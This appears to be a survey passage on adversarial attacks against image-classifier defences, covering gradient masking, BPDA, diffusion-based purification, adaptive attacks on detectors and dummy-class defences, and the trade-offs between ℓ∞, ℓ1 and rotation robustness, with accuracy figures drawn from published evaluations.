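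Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker looks for her adversarial example among the pictures that the generator can produce, by solving

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · (loss that falls as the classifier gets G(z) wrong)

A perfect version of the defence would return such a picture unchanged, since the closest generated picture to G(z) is G(z) itself. The attacker therefore only has to differentiate through the generator once. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples of this kind for every digit they tried, with perturbations less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

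However, these examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its search is imperfect and returns a slightly different picture, which was often enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which reduced the defence's accuracy to 55%. They also used BPDA on PixelDefend, a similar defence that shifts each picture towards more probable pixel values. So reparameterisation showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN is unsound, but in this study it never broke a defence as designed.

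### Nine defences from one conference

All these defences come from the leading machine-learning conference ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations) in 2018. Athalye and colleagues examined nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly, within each paper's own threat model.

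| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Clean-up of photographs | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and placing | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | one-step attack only | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% |
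| Local intrinsic dimensionality | own attack never succeeded | 5% |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the datasets and budgets differ. In the case of Defense-GAN, the designers' attack had no limit on the size of its perturbation and should have succeeded every time, so its failure was already a sign of masking. (A later section covers such signs.)

Local intrinsic dimensionality is a method for detecting adversarial examples and was never meant as a defence. It measures the distances between an input's hidden-layer values and those of its nearest neighbours. As the input changes, so do its nearest neighbours, and the gradient computed for the current ones misleads the attacker. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

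Only two of the nine defences did not mask their gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. Under attack, the version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the other kept 15% against perturbations about half as large.

Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but all nine had passed peer review and argued that their defences resisted an attacker who knew how they worked, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for the seven failures. Evaluations can also go wrong in ways other than masking, and the next section covers the thirteen later defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

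### Defensive distillation

Researchers had already seen a defence of this kind fail two years earlier. Defensive distillation trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels, and trains a second network of the same shape on them. Both networks compute probabilities from their logits z with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains at a high temperature T, such as 100, then runs the second network at T = 1. The designers reported that one attack's success rate on digits fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped FGSM.

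Dividing by 100 shrinks the differences between logits, so the network learns during training to make its logits about 100 times larger. They stay that large when the defender sets T back to 1. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each picture and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

Large logits can make the gradient zero because computers round very small numbers to zero. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. If the correct class's logit is 5 higher than another's, the other class has a probability of at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, which leaves a usable slope. If it is 500 higher, the probability is at most e⁻⁵⁰⁰, about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about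 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. When this happens for every wrong class, the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1 and all the slopes are zero.

Defensive distillation hides gradients by enlarging the logits, but an attacker can undo this by shrinking them before computing probabilities. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, that change and two other small ones let an existing attack produce a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average.

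Carlini and Wagner's later attack, described in the previous section, uses the logits instead of the probabilities. It succeeded on 100% of pictures under ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the size of the perturbation their attack needed.

Distillation raised the average ℓ2 perturbation for random target classes on CIFAR-10 from 0.33 to 0.60, a larger effect than Carlini and Wagner's description of "almost no value" suggests. It also made transfer harder. Examples made on an ordinary digit network needed a confidence setting, κ, of 40 to fool a distilled network every time, compared with 20 to fool another ordinary network.

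Rounded-off gradients do not explain every failed attack. An older attack that changes pixels a few at a time failed even when it worked from the logits, because it gives a change in an irrelevant logit the same weight as a change in one that affects the answer. FGSM still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they could not say why. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), researchers who had helped propose the original defence later revised distillation to try to get round gradient masking.

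### Purification by diffusion models

Clean-up defences returned in a much stronger form with diffusion models, networks that generate pictures by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which first adds noise to the input:

noisy picture = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, which should restore a natural picture, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. There must be enough noise to mask the perturbation, but not so much that it erases what the picture shows.

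This design combines random draws with a long chain of network evaluations. Computing its gradient in the normal way also takes a lot of memory, because it means storing the intermediate values of every denoising step. The original DiffPure evaluation used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this evaluation measured 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack.

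The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The shorter chain fits in memory, so the attacker can differentiate through it directly. They attacked DiffPure at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using PGD with EOT over 20 draws.

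| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

BPDA, which had broken many earlier defences, was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a picture, so the identity function approximates them well. A diffusion model makes larger changes, even to clean pictures, so the approximation is worse.

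A weak attack can also hide the harm a design choice does. GDMP, a related purifier, guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input. Lee and Kim measured about 75% accuracy under BPDA with and without this guidance. Under PGD with surrogate gradients, accuracy was 24.06% with guidance and 38.44% without.

Lee and Kim then proposed their own purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, starting with small amounts. Its accuracy was 55.82% under the strongest attack they ran on it, higher than DiffPure's but lower than the 66.01% of an adversarially trained model of the same size.

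### The defenders' replies

Researchers who wanted to keep purification largely accepted the lower figures. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier attacks on DiffPure too weak, computed gradients through the whole purification process, and measured 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's result. It then proposed a replacement for DiffPure's diffusion model.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) looked for the source of the robustness that remained. It gave the attacker the random draws and concluded that purifiers depend on randomness to avoid attacks and have little ability to remove perturbations. This undermines the original account of why purification works, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness, because a defender may legitimately keep fresh random draws secret. The paper proposed training the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations as well.

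*DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add only a little noise are more vulnerable, and attributed this partly to gradients being easier to compute through their shorter process. Some of the apparent benefit of a longer process may therefore come from the difficulty of computing gradients, which better tools would remove.

### Measuring a defence that answers at random

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in the software other groups had used to compute full gradients. For example, rounding in a common library made the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Many attacks also averaged over too few draws. With corrected code, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05%, from the 62.11% another group had reported. That is no lower than Lee and Kim's figure, although Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps.

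They also objected to how evaluations count successes. Most evaluations purify the final adversarial example once and check the label, but a randomised defence may produce a different label next time. Suppose an example fools the classifier on 20% of random draws, so that the attack fails a single test 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit the example ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success, yet a defender who purifies it ten times and takes a majority vote will almost always get the right label.

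Kassis and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy under attack when one wrong answer in ten counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% under majority vote. The lower figure applies to a spam filter, where a sender can keep trying, but it would understate the robustness of a system that votes.

Correcting the gradient code also made an attack called DiffHammer stronger. Accuracy on the one-in-ten measure was 22.66% with DiffHammer's own gradient code and 10.16% with the corrected code.

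The largest drop came from MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original evaluation reported 92.67% accuracy under attack. With the second derivatives included, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73% when one wrong answer in 128 purifications counted as a failure, and 25.78% under majority vote. The majority-vote figure is the fairer comparison, and it is still below DiffPure's.

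Their last attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise doesn't easily obscure. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even under majority vote. But the attack limits the perturbation by a measure of visual similarity rather than an ℓ∞ budget, so this result doesn't lower the ℓ∞ estimate of 39.45%.

*TARO* (2026), which proposes another purifier, confirmed the result for a DiffPure variant, whose accuracy fell to 0.0% under the smooth attack. It reports substantially higher accuracy for its own purifier, including on examples made against the DiffPure variant. So far only the purifier's designers have measured this accuracy, as was once true of DiffPure's 70.64%.

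### Evaluating purifiers in 2026

New purifiers continue to appear, and their designers test them more rigorously than DiffPure's designers did. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's advice and uses PGD with EOT over 20 draws. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) shows how to compute exact gradients in limited memory, but still describes random, many-step purifiers as challenging to evaluate because of memory limits and unstable results.

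Practice varies, however. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion models, and one in which PGD with EOT did better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, on its own purifier to allow a fair comparison with adversarial training. Lee and Kim measured a gap of almost 17 points between the two attacks on DiffPure. Full gradients may narrow that gap, but the comparison is fair only if AutoAttack is about as effective against a purifier as against an adversarially trained model.

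## Attacks fitted to the defence

Even with exact gradients, an attack can fail because it maximises the wrong quantity. Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat the scores cat 4, dog 2 and fox 1, and the attacker tries to maximise the highest score for a wrong label. One permitted perturbation raises every score by 10. Dog rises to 12, but cat rises to 14, so the label stays the same. Another permitted perturbation changes the scores to cat 3, dog 3.5 and fox 1, so the label becomes dog. A perfect optimiser would choose the first perturbation, because 12 is larger than 3.5, and would miss the adversarial example.

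Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. The attacker's loss in this example is inconsistent. The highest score for any wrong label minus the cat score would be consistent, because it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. It equals −2 for the first perturbation and 0.5 for the second. More steps or restarts can't fix an inconsistent loss, because they only bring the search closer to a maximum that may not be an adversarial example.

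For an ordinary classifier, a suitable loss is easy to write. But many defences add a detector, a vote or extra classes, and then fooling the classifier is no longer the same as fooling the defence. The attacker has to work out what counts as success and write a loss for it. An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works.

### Detecting adversarial examples

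Because labelling adversarial examples correctly proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. An attacker then needs a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such schemes from seven papers. Most relied on a property that seemed to separate adversarial pictures from ordinary ones. Several used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each picture as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training data.

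| What the scheme relied on | How the attack got past it |
| --- | --- |
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Aim for one of the ordinary classes |
| A second network that inspects the picture | Combine both networks in one loss |
| A second network that inspects hidden-layer values | Use the same combined loss |
| Unusual use of the least important PCA patterns | Change only the most important patterns |
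| A classifier that sees only the most important PCA patterns | Attack that classifier directly |
| PCA of hidden-layer values | The standard attack already worked |
| A statistical test comparing two sets of pictures | The standard attack already worked |
| Few training pictures with similar hidden-layer values | Add a penalty for being far from them |
| Disagreement when the network randomly switches off hidden values | Fool many random versions at once |
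| A change of label after blurring | Treat the blur as an extra layer |

The combined loss treats the classifier and the detector as one network with an extra class for rejected pictures. If the detector's score D is above zero when it rejects a picture, the extra class gets the score

(D + 1) × (the classifier's highest logit)

If the highest logit is 6 and the detector score is 0.5, the extra class scores 9, so the combined network rejects the picture. If the detector score is −0.5, the extra class scores only 3, and the network gives its ordinary label. An attacker who makes the combined network answer "dog" has fooled both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this form because its values stay on a similar scale to the logits, which avoids the problem with the weight c described earlier. Their attack succeeded every time against the network that inspects pictures.

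The same formula failed against the scheme that randomly switches off hidden values, because that scheme measures disagreement between probabilities, which brought back the problem with c. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported a strong defence. Carlini and Wagner instead dropped the formula and averaged the ordinary attack loss over many random versions of the network. If nearly all versions give the same wrong label, there is little disagreement for the detector to measure.

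Some of the properties had little to do with adversarial examples in general. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the pixels around the edge are almost always blank, and the least important PCA patterns consist mostly of those pixels. Typical attacks change these pixels, which makes the attacks detectable. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference in the PCA patterns between adversarial and normal images.

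Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten schemes added no robustness, three added a little and two helped only on simple data. The random switching did best, forcing the attacker to use perturbations nearly five times larger on CIFAR-10, although they were still too small to see. These attacks looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, with no fixed limit on its size, so a success rate of 100% doesn't mean that a scheme was useless against smaller perturbations. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes because the designers had not released their code.

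### Combining weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three combinations of detectors to see whether several that each catch some adversarial examples could together catch nearly all of them.

The defence called feature squeezing classifies a picture as it is, with fewer colour levels, and after smoothing, and rejects it if the three answers differ too much. Its designers expected the two changes to complement each other, because reducing colour levels removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool the classifier was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the combination, only 23% more than with colour reduction, the stronger of the two parts.

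On CIFAR-10, the attack used an average perturbation of 0.945 against colour reduction alone but only 0.601 against the combination. An image that gets past the combined defence should nearly always get past colour reduction alone, so the lower figure suggests that the first attack used much larger perturbations than necessary.

The second combination used specialist classifiers for groups of easily confused classes, and raised the perturbation needed by about 6%. The third combined three detectors from the table above: the network that inspects pictures, the network that inspects hidden-layer values, and the comparison with similar training pictures. It raised the average perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible. A likely reason, according to He and colleagues, is that attacks on one detector often fool the others. The comparison with training pictures missed 96% of the adversarial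 examples made only to fool the network that inspects pictures, and the network that inspects hidden-layer values missed 43% of them.

### Thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020

Designers responded to results like these by testing their defences more carefully. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the newer tests could be trusted, the team chose thirteen defences that had passed peer review at a leading conference (ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS). Each defence illustrated a different idea, and where two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, the team included only one.

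Tramèr and colleagues weakened all thirteen defences and published every case they had selected. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, but it covers many kinds of defence. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues sorted their methods into six themes.

| Theme | Example | Defences, out of 13 |
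| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack the whole defence, including any processing of the input | One defence blends the input with other pictures. Including the blending in the attack cut accuracy from about 57% to 43.9% | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter | One classifier adds four terms to score each class, but only one term affected the answer | 6 |
| Choose an objective that simplifies the attack | One defence picks the nearest of ten fixed points. Aiming at each point directly cut accuracy to under 0.5% | 6 |
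| Use a consistent loss | See the detectors below | 5 |
| Try different ways of optimising | For a group of networks trained to disagree, better PGD settings cut accuracy from 48% to 7%, and a different attack cut it to 0% | 5 |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | One defence combined with adversarial training kept 32%, while adversarial training alone kept over 40% | 3 |

They also tried to keep every attack simple, because each extra component can hide an error.

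### k-Winners-Take-All

Unlike most defences that mask their gradients, k-Winners-Take-All (Xiao and colleagues, 2020) does so deliberately. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are kept, making the output jump. Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, and 50.0% when they added adversarial training.

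The defence's designers had tested it with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with transfer attacks, which they took to be the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because a transfer attack depends on how closely the substitute model resembles the target. When they plotted the loss near unaltered pictures, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within changes of at most 0.1%. The gradient describes only the flat stretch around the current point, so it does not show where the jumps are.

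The attacker therefore needs the general slope over a wider area. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradients over 20,000 copies of the picture, each with random noise added. The typical size of the noise equalled the perturbation budget. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinary version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second model had almost no robustness because it had been trained against an attack that couldn't find useful directions in which to change the picture.

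### Detectors built by adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected a defence called asymmetrical adversarial training (Yin and colleagues, 2020) to withstand their attacks. The defence has one detector for each class, trained to give low scores to adversarial examples made from pictures of other classes. An ordinary classifier labels the picture, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects it. None of these networks seemed likely to mask its gradients, and Yin and colleagues had written an adaptive attack for the whole system.

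Their attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest detector score among all the wrong classes. But only the detector for the predicted class can reject the picture. If the classifier predicts "dog" but the fox detector has the highest score, the attack uses its allowed perturbation to raise the fox score while the dog detector still rejects the picture.

For each of the nine wrong classes, the new attack makes the classifier choose that class and then raises the score of that class's detector. It keeps the best of the nine results. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary pictures, the attack reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence has no separate classifier and picks the class with the highest detector score. Its designers had attacked it with the inconsistent loss from the cat example. An attack with a consistent loss reduced its accuracy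 from 55% to 37%.

Neither figure fell to zero. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so Tramèr and colleagues thought accuracy was unlikely to fall much further, though they had no proof.

Another detector in the study failed because its designers had assumed that all adversarial examples share the traits produced by existing attacks. It rejects pictures whose logits change too much when it adds random noise. PGD makes the model unusually confident, while attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop next to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the answer. The detector picks up both effects. Its designers had also tried PGD with EOT, the averaging method described in the previous section, and still reported a 71.4% detection rate.

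Tramèr and colleagues instead used the feature-matching attack described earlier, with the logits of an ordinary picture from another class as the target. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacks. When they added EOT's averaging to this more suitable loss, the detector caught none.

### A code made of many networks

The defence with error-correcting codes (Verma and Swami, 2019) gives each class a string of zeros and ones, and trains one network to predict each digit. If the code for "cat" is 0011 and the four networks output 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the nearest code is the one for "cat". The answer can still be right when one or two networks are wrong. Each network learns a different task, so the designers hoped that a perturbation would rarely fool many of them. They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

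They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey. No classifier can be that accurate on identical pictures, so the attack must have been failing. The designers had instead taken the fall in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking.

The cause was in the code that joined the networks together. It squeezed each output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, converted the results to probabilities and took another logarithm to compute the loss. These steps lose precision in ordinary computer arithmetic. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm, and used Carlini and Wagner's loss on the scores. Accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and accepted a success at any step of the search.

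The idea may still have some value. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, redesigned these ensembles, tested them against adaptive attacks and found them more robust than ordinary ensembles. A form of adversarial training improved the redesigned ensembles further.

### Why earlier adaptive attacks failed

In their notes, Tramèr and colleagues list no specific analysis of adaptive attacks for three of the thirteen defences. Most of the others had faced attacks that their designers called adaptive. Often, the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering what attack the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues partly blame papers that break defences, because these usually show only the final attack and not how the attackers developed it.

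ME-Net, for example, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture. Its designers attacked it with BPDA, a method that uses stand-in gradients and had broken similar defences, but they did not average over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 random deletions at each step reduced accuracy from 35% to 15%.

Other designers did write new losses but made them too complicated. One detector accepts a picture only if noise doesn't change its label but an attack can change it within a few steps. The designers' attack summed four loss terms to meet these conditions, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term would dominate the others. They instead made a picture that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence, then moved it in a straight line back towards the original until it passed both checks. This attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

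No theme in the table applied to more than seven defences, and even the advice to use a consistent loss had an exception. One defence takes a vote among three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two confident networks are enough to win the vote, but the attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. They treat attacks written for earlier defences as a basic check, since a defence can stop a known attack without being robust. They argue that people must design the decisive attack by hand (a later section covers attempts to automate this).

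### Ensemble everything everywhere

The same problem arose four years later with a defence that looked unusually convincing. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows a network several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and takes a prediction from each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score across the layers from all that class's scores. For each class it returns the third-highest result, so one or two layers with extreme scores can't decide the answer.

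They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without adversarial training. They also showed that attacks on the model produce changes that people can recognise. For example, an attack that starts from a blank image and targets a class produces features of that class. They considered this a side effect of robustness.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used the released code to train the models and attacked them at a budget of 8/255. The first row below is PGD, and each later row adds something to the one above it.

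| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Crafted on a copy that averages predictions | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, different loss and other settings | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average while crafting the perturbation, then testing the result on the real defence, lowered accuracy on both datasets more than the other changes made to the basic PGD attack. This goes against the advice to attack the whole defence, but it worked because CrossMax obstructed the search for a perturbation and added little protection. Zhang and colleagues used 100 test pictures, so the figures are uncertain by several percentage points. They also could not test the larger models behind the designers' best results, because nobody had released them.

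The recognisable changes were real but proved little. Robust models often produce them, and so had ME-Net, which was only slightly robust.

In the first version of this re-evaluation, a bug let the attack exceed its perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's perturbation from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture, so after k stages a pixel could have changed by up to k × 8/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug and reported perturbations of up to 160/255, twenty times the budget.

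Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value only if every adversarial example counted is valid. An attack that exceeds the perturbation budget can make a defence look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack, thanked Fort and published the figures in the table. They now save the finished images to disk and test them against the original defence with a separate program. Fort maintains that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" within the proper budget. This is consistent with the measured 11% to 14%, but it is a much weaker claim than the original.

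### Dummy classes

A newer type of defence exploits the standard definition of a successful attack. DUCAT (Wang and colleagues, 2024) doubles the number of outputs by adding a dummy class for each real one. Training pushes adversarial examples of a cat towards the "dummy cat" output, which the defence then counts as "cat".

Suppose that, partway through an attack on a picture of a cat, the logits are 2 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 1 for "dog", the highest of all the others. A standard attack compares the true class with everything else:

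2 − max(3, 1) = −1

The result is negative, so the attack counts a success. The defence, however, turns "dummy cat" back into "cat" and gives the right answer. The correct test compares the better of the two cat outputs with the rest:

max(2, 3) − 1 = 2

This is positive, so the attack has failed. To fool the defence, the attacker must make the dog logit higher than both cat logits. A standard attack's objective doesn't require this, because raising the dummy logit is enough to meet it. An evaluator who scores the defence's final labels then records that the attack failed on this picture.

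Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, wrote a loss that pushes down both cat outputs, with more weight on whichever is higher:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (true logit − dummy logit)))

The true class gets weight α and the dummy gets 1 − α. For one of the models tested, the attack worked best with c at about 2. In the example, this gives the true class 12% of the weight and the dummy 88%. If the dummy logit falls below the true one, most of the weight moves to the true class. A very large c would put nearly all the weight on one output at a time, which worked less well. The attack stops early only when the correct test is negative.

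Yu and colleagues tested DUCAT on CIFAR-10 in combination with three forms of adversarial training, at a budget of 8/255.

| DUCAT combined with | AutoAttack | DAWA, strongest version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 57.18% | 31.32% |

DAWA's basic version lowered the first model's accuracy more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The exact values are less certain than the two decimal places suggest, since a chart in the same paper instead gives 26.42% for that model under DAWA. The choice of attack also reversed the ranking, with the MART version looking weakest under AutoAttack but proving the most robust under DAWA. Tramèr and colleagues had measured over 40% robust accuracy for a network of the same design with adversarial training alone, so the dummy classes may have reduced robustness.

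## Robustness to one type of perturbation but not another

The adaptive attacks in the last section used new search methods but allowed only the same changes to the input. Even a perfect search would measure robustness only to those changes. A defence that really resists one type of perturbation may barely resist another, and training it against the second type may weaken it against the first.

### Comparing the permitted sets

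Two common budgets for CIFAR-10, with its 3,072 input values, are 8/255 under ℓ∞ and 0.5 under ℓ2. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every value produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of

8/255 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an attacker with the ℓ2 budget can spend all of it on one value and change that value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Neither set contains the other, so a defence can be perfectly robust within one and fail in the other.

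Some changes that people barely notice lie far outside both sets. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of moving a picture sideways by one pixel. If the picture is black on the left and white on the right, the shift changes one column of 32 pixels, or 96 values, from one extreme to the other.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
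| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A black-and-white edge moves by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 | 96 |

Raising a budget until it covers everything doesn't work. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would include every perturbation within the ℓ2 budget, but it would also let the attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey.

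### A task in which no classifier can resist both

A defender could instead train one model against several perturbation types. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that this must fail for some data. They call two perturbation types mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower average error over the two than a classifier that ignores its input. With two equally common classes, this means every classifier has an average error of at least one half.

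The example has two classes, +1 and −1. The first input value, x₀, equals the correct class with probability p and the opposite class otherwise. Each of the other d values follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on +η for class +1 and on −η for class −1. Because η = α/√d for some constant α, each of these values alone is a weak predictor of the class, but their sum predicts it well. The attacker may change the input by up to either 2η in ℓ∞ norm or 2 in ℓ1 norm.

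With d = 3,072, p = 95% and α = 2, η is about 0.036. Two simple classifiers then have the following accuracies.

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget of 0.072 | ℓ1 budget of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the other values | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.5% |

The ℓ∞ attacker can hardly change x₀, but she can shift each of the other 3,072 values by 0.072, which moves their sum by about 222. The sum is typically about 111 from zero, so she can usually flip its sign. The ℓ1 attacker can move the sum by only 2, but she can instead apply her entire allowed change to x₀ and turn +1 into −1.

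Combining both kinds of evidence doesn't make a classifier robust to both attacks. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker takes an input from class +1 and lowers the weak values until they look like those of class −1, leaving x₀ unchanged, while the ℓ1 attacker takes an input from class −1 and flips x₀, leaving the weak values unchanged. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution, but their correct labels differ. If a classifier labels some fraction of one kind correctly, it mislabels at least that fraction of the other, so its average error over the two kinds is at least one half.

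Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the values in a grid, and the attacker hides x₀ by moving it to one of N positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions. A classifier that relies on x₀ may then read the wrong value, while one that relies on the weak values is vulnerable to ℓ∞ changes. The average error here is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N, so robustness to one type nearly, but not completely, rules out robustness to the other.

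These data are far simpler than photographs, and the theorems don't imply that a classifier of real images must make the same choice. Tramèr and Boneh suggest only that real networks may rely on superficial patterns that behave like the weak values.

### The cost on real pictures

Tramèr and Boneh measured the conflict on real data by training networks on several perturbation types at once. For each training picture they ran one attack per type, then trained either on all the perturbed pictures or only on the most damaging one. Each extra type requires another attack at every training step, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of types.

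They also needed a better ℓ1 attack. Ordinary PGD is very slow under ℓ1 because the steepest step changes only the value with the largest slope. Their version changes a chosen share of the values at each step. Without this attack, the networks would have trained against a weak one, with the consequences described earlier.

The table shows results for training on the most damaging type. If one network could match separate networks trained for each type, its accuracy against an attacker who picks the more damaging type for each picture would be at most the lower of the two separate accuracies. The last column covers an attacker who mixes the types, for example by using half of the ℓ∞ budget and half of the permitted rotation.

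| Data and perturbation types | Best possible without a conflict | Worse type for each picture | Mixed types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation or shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

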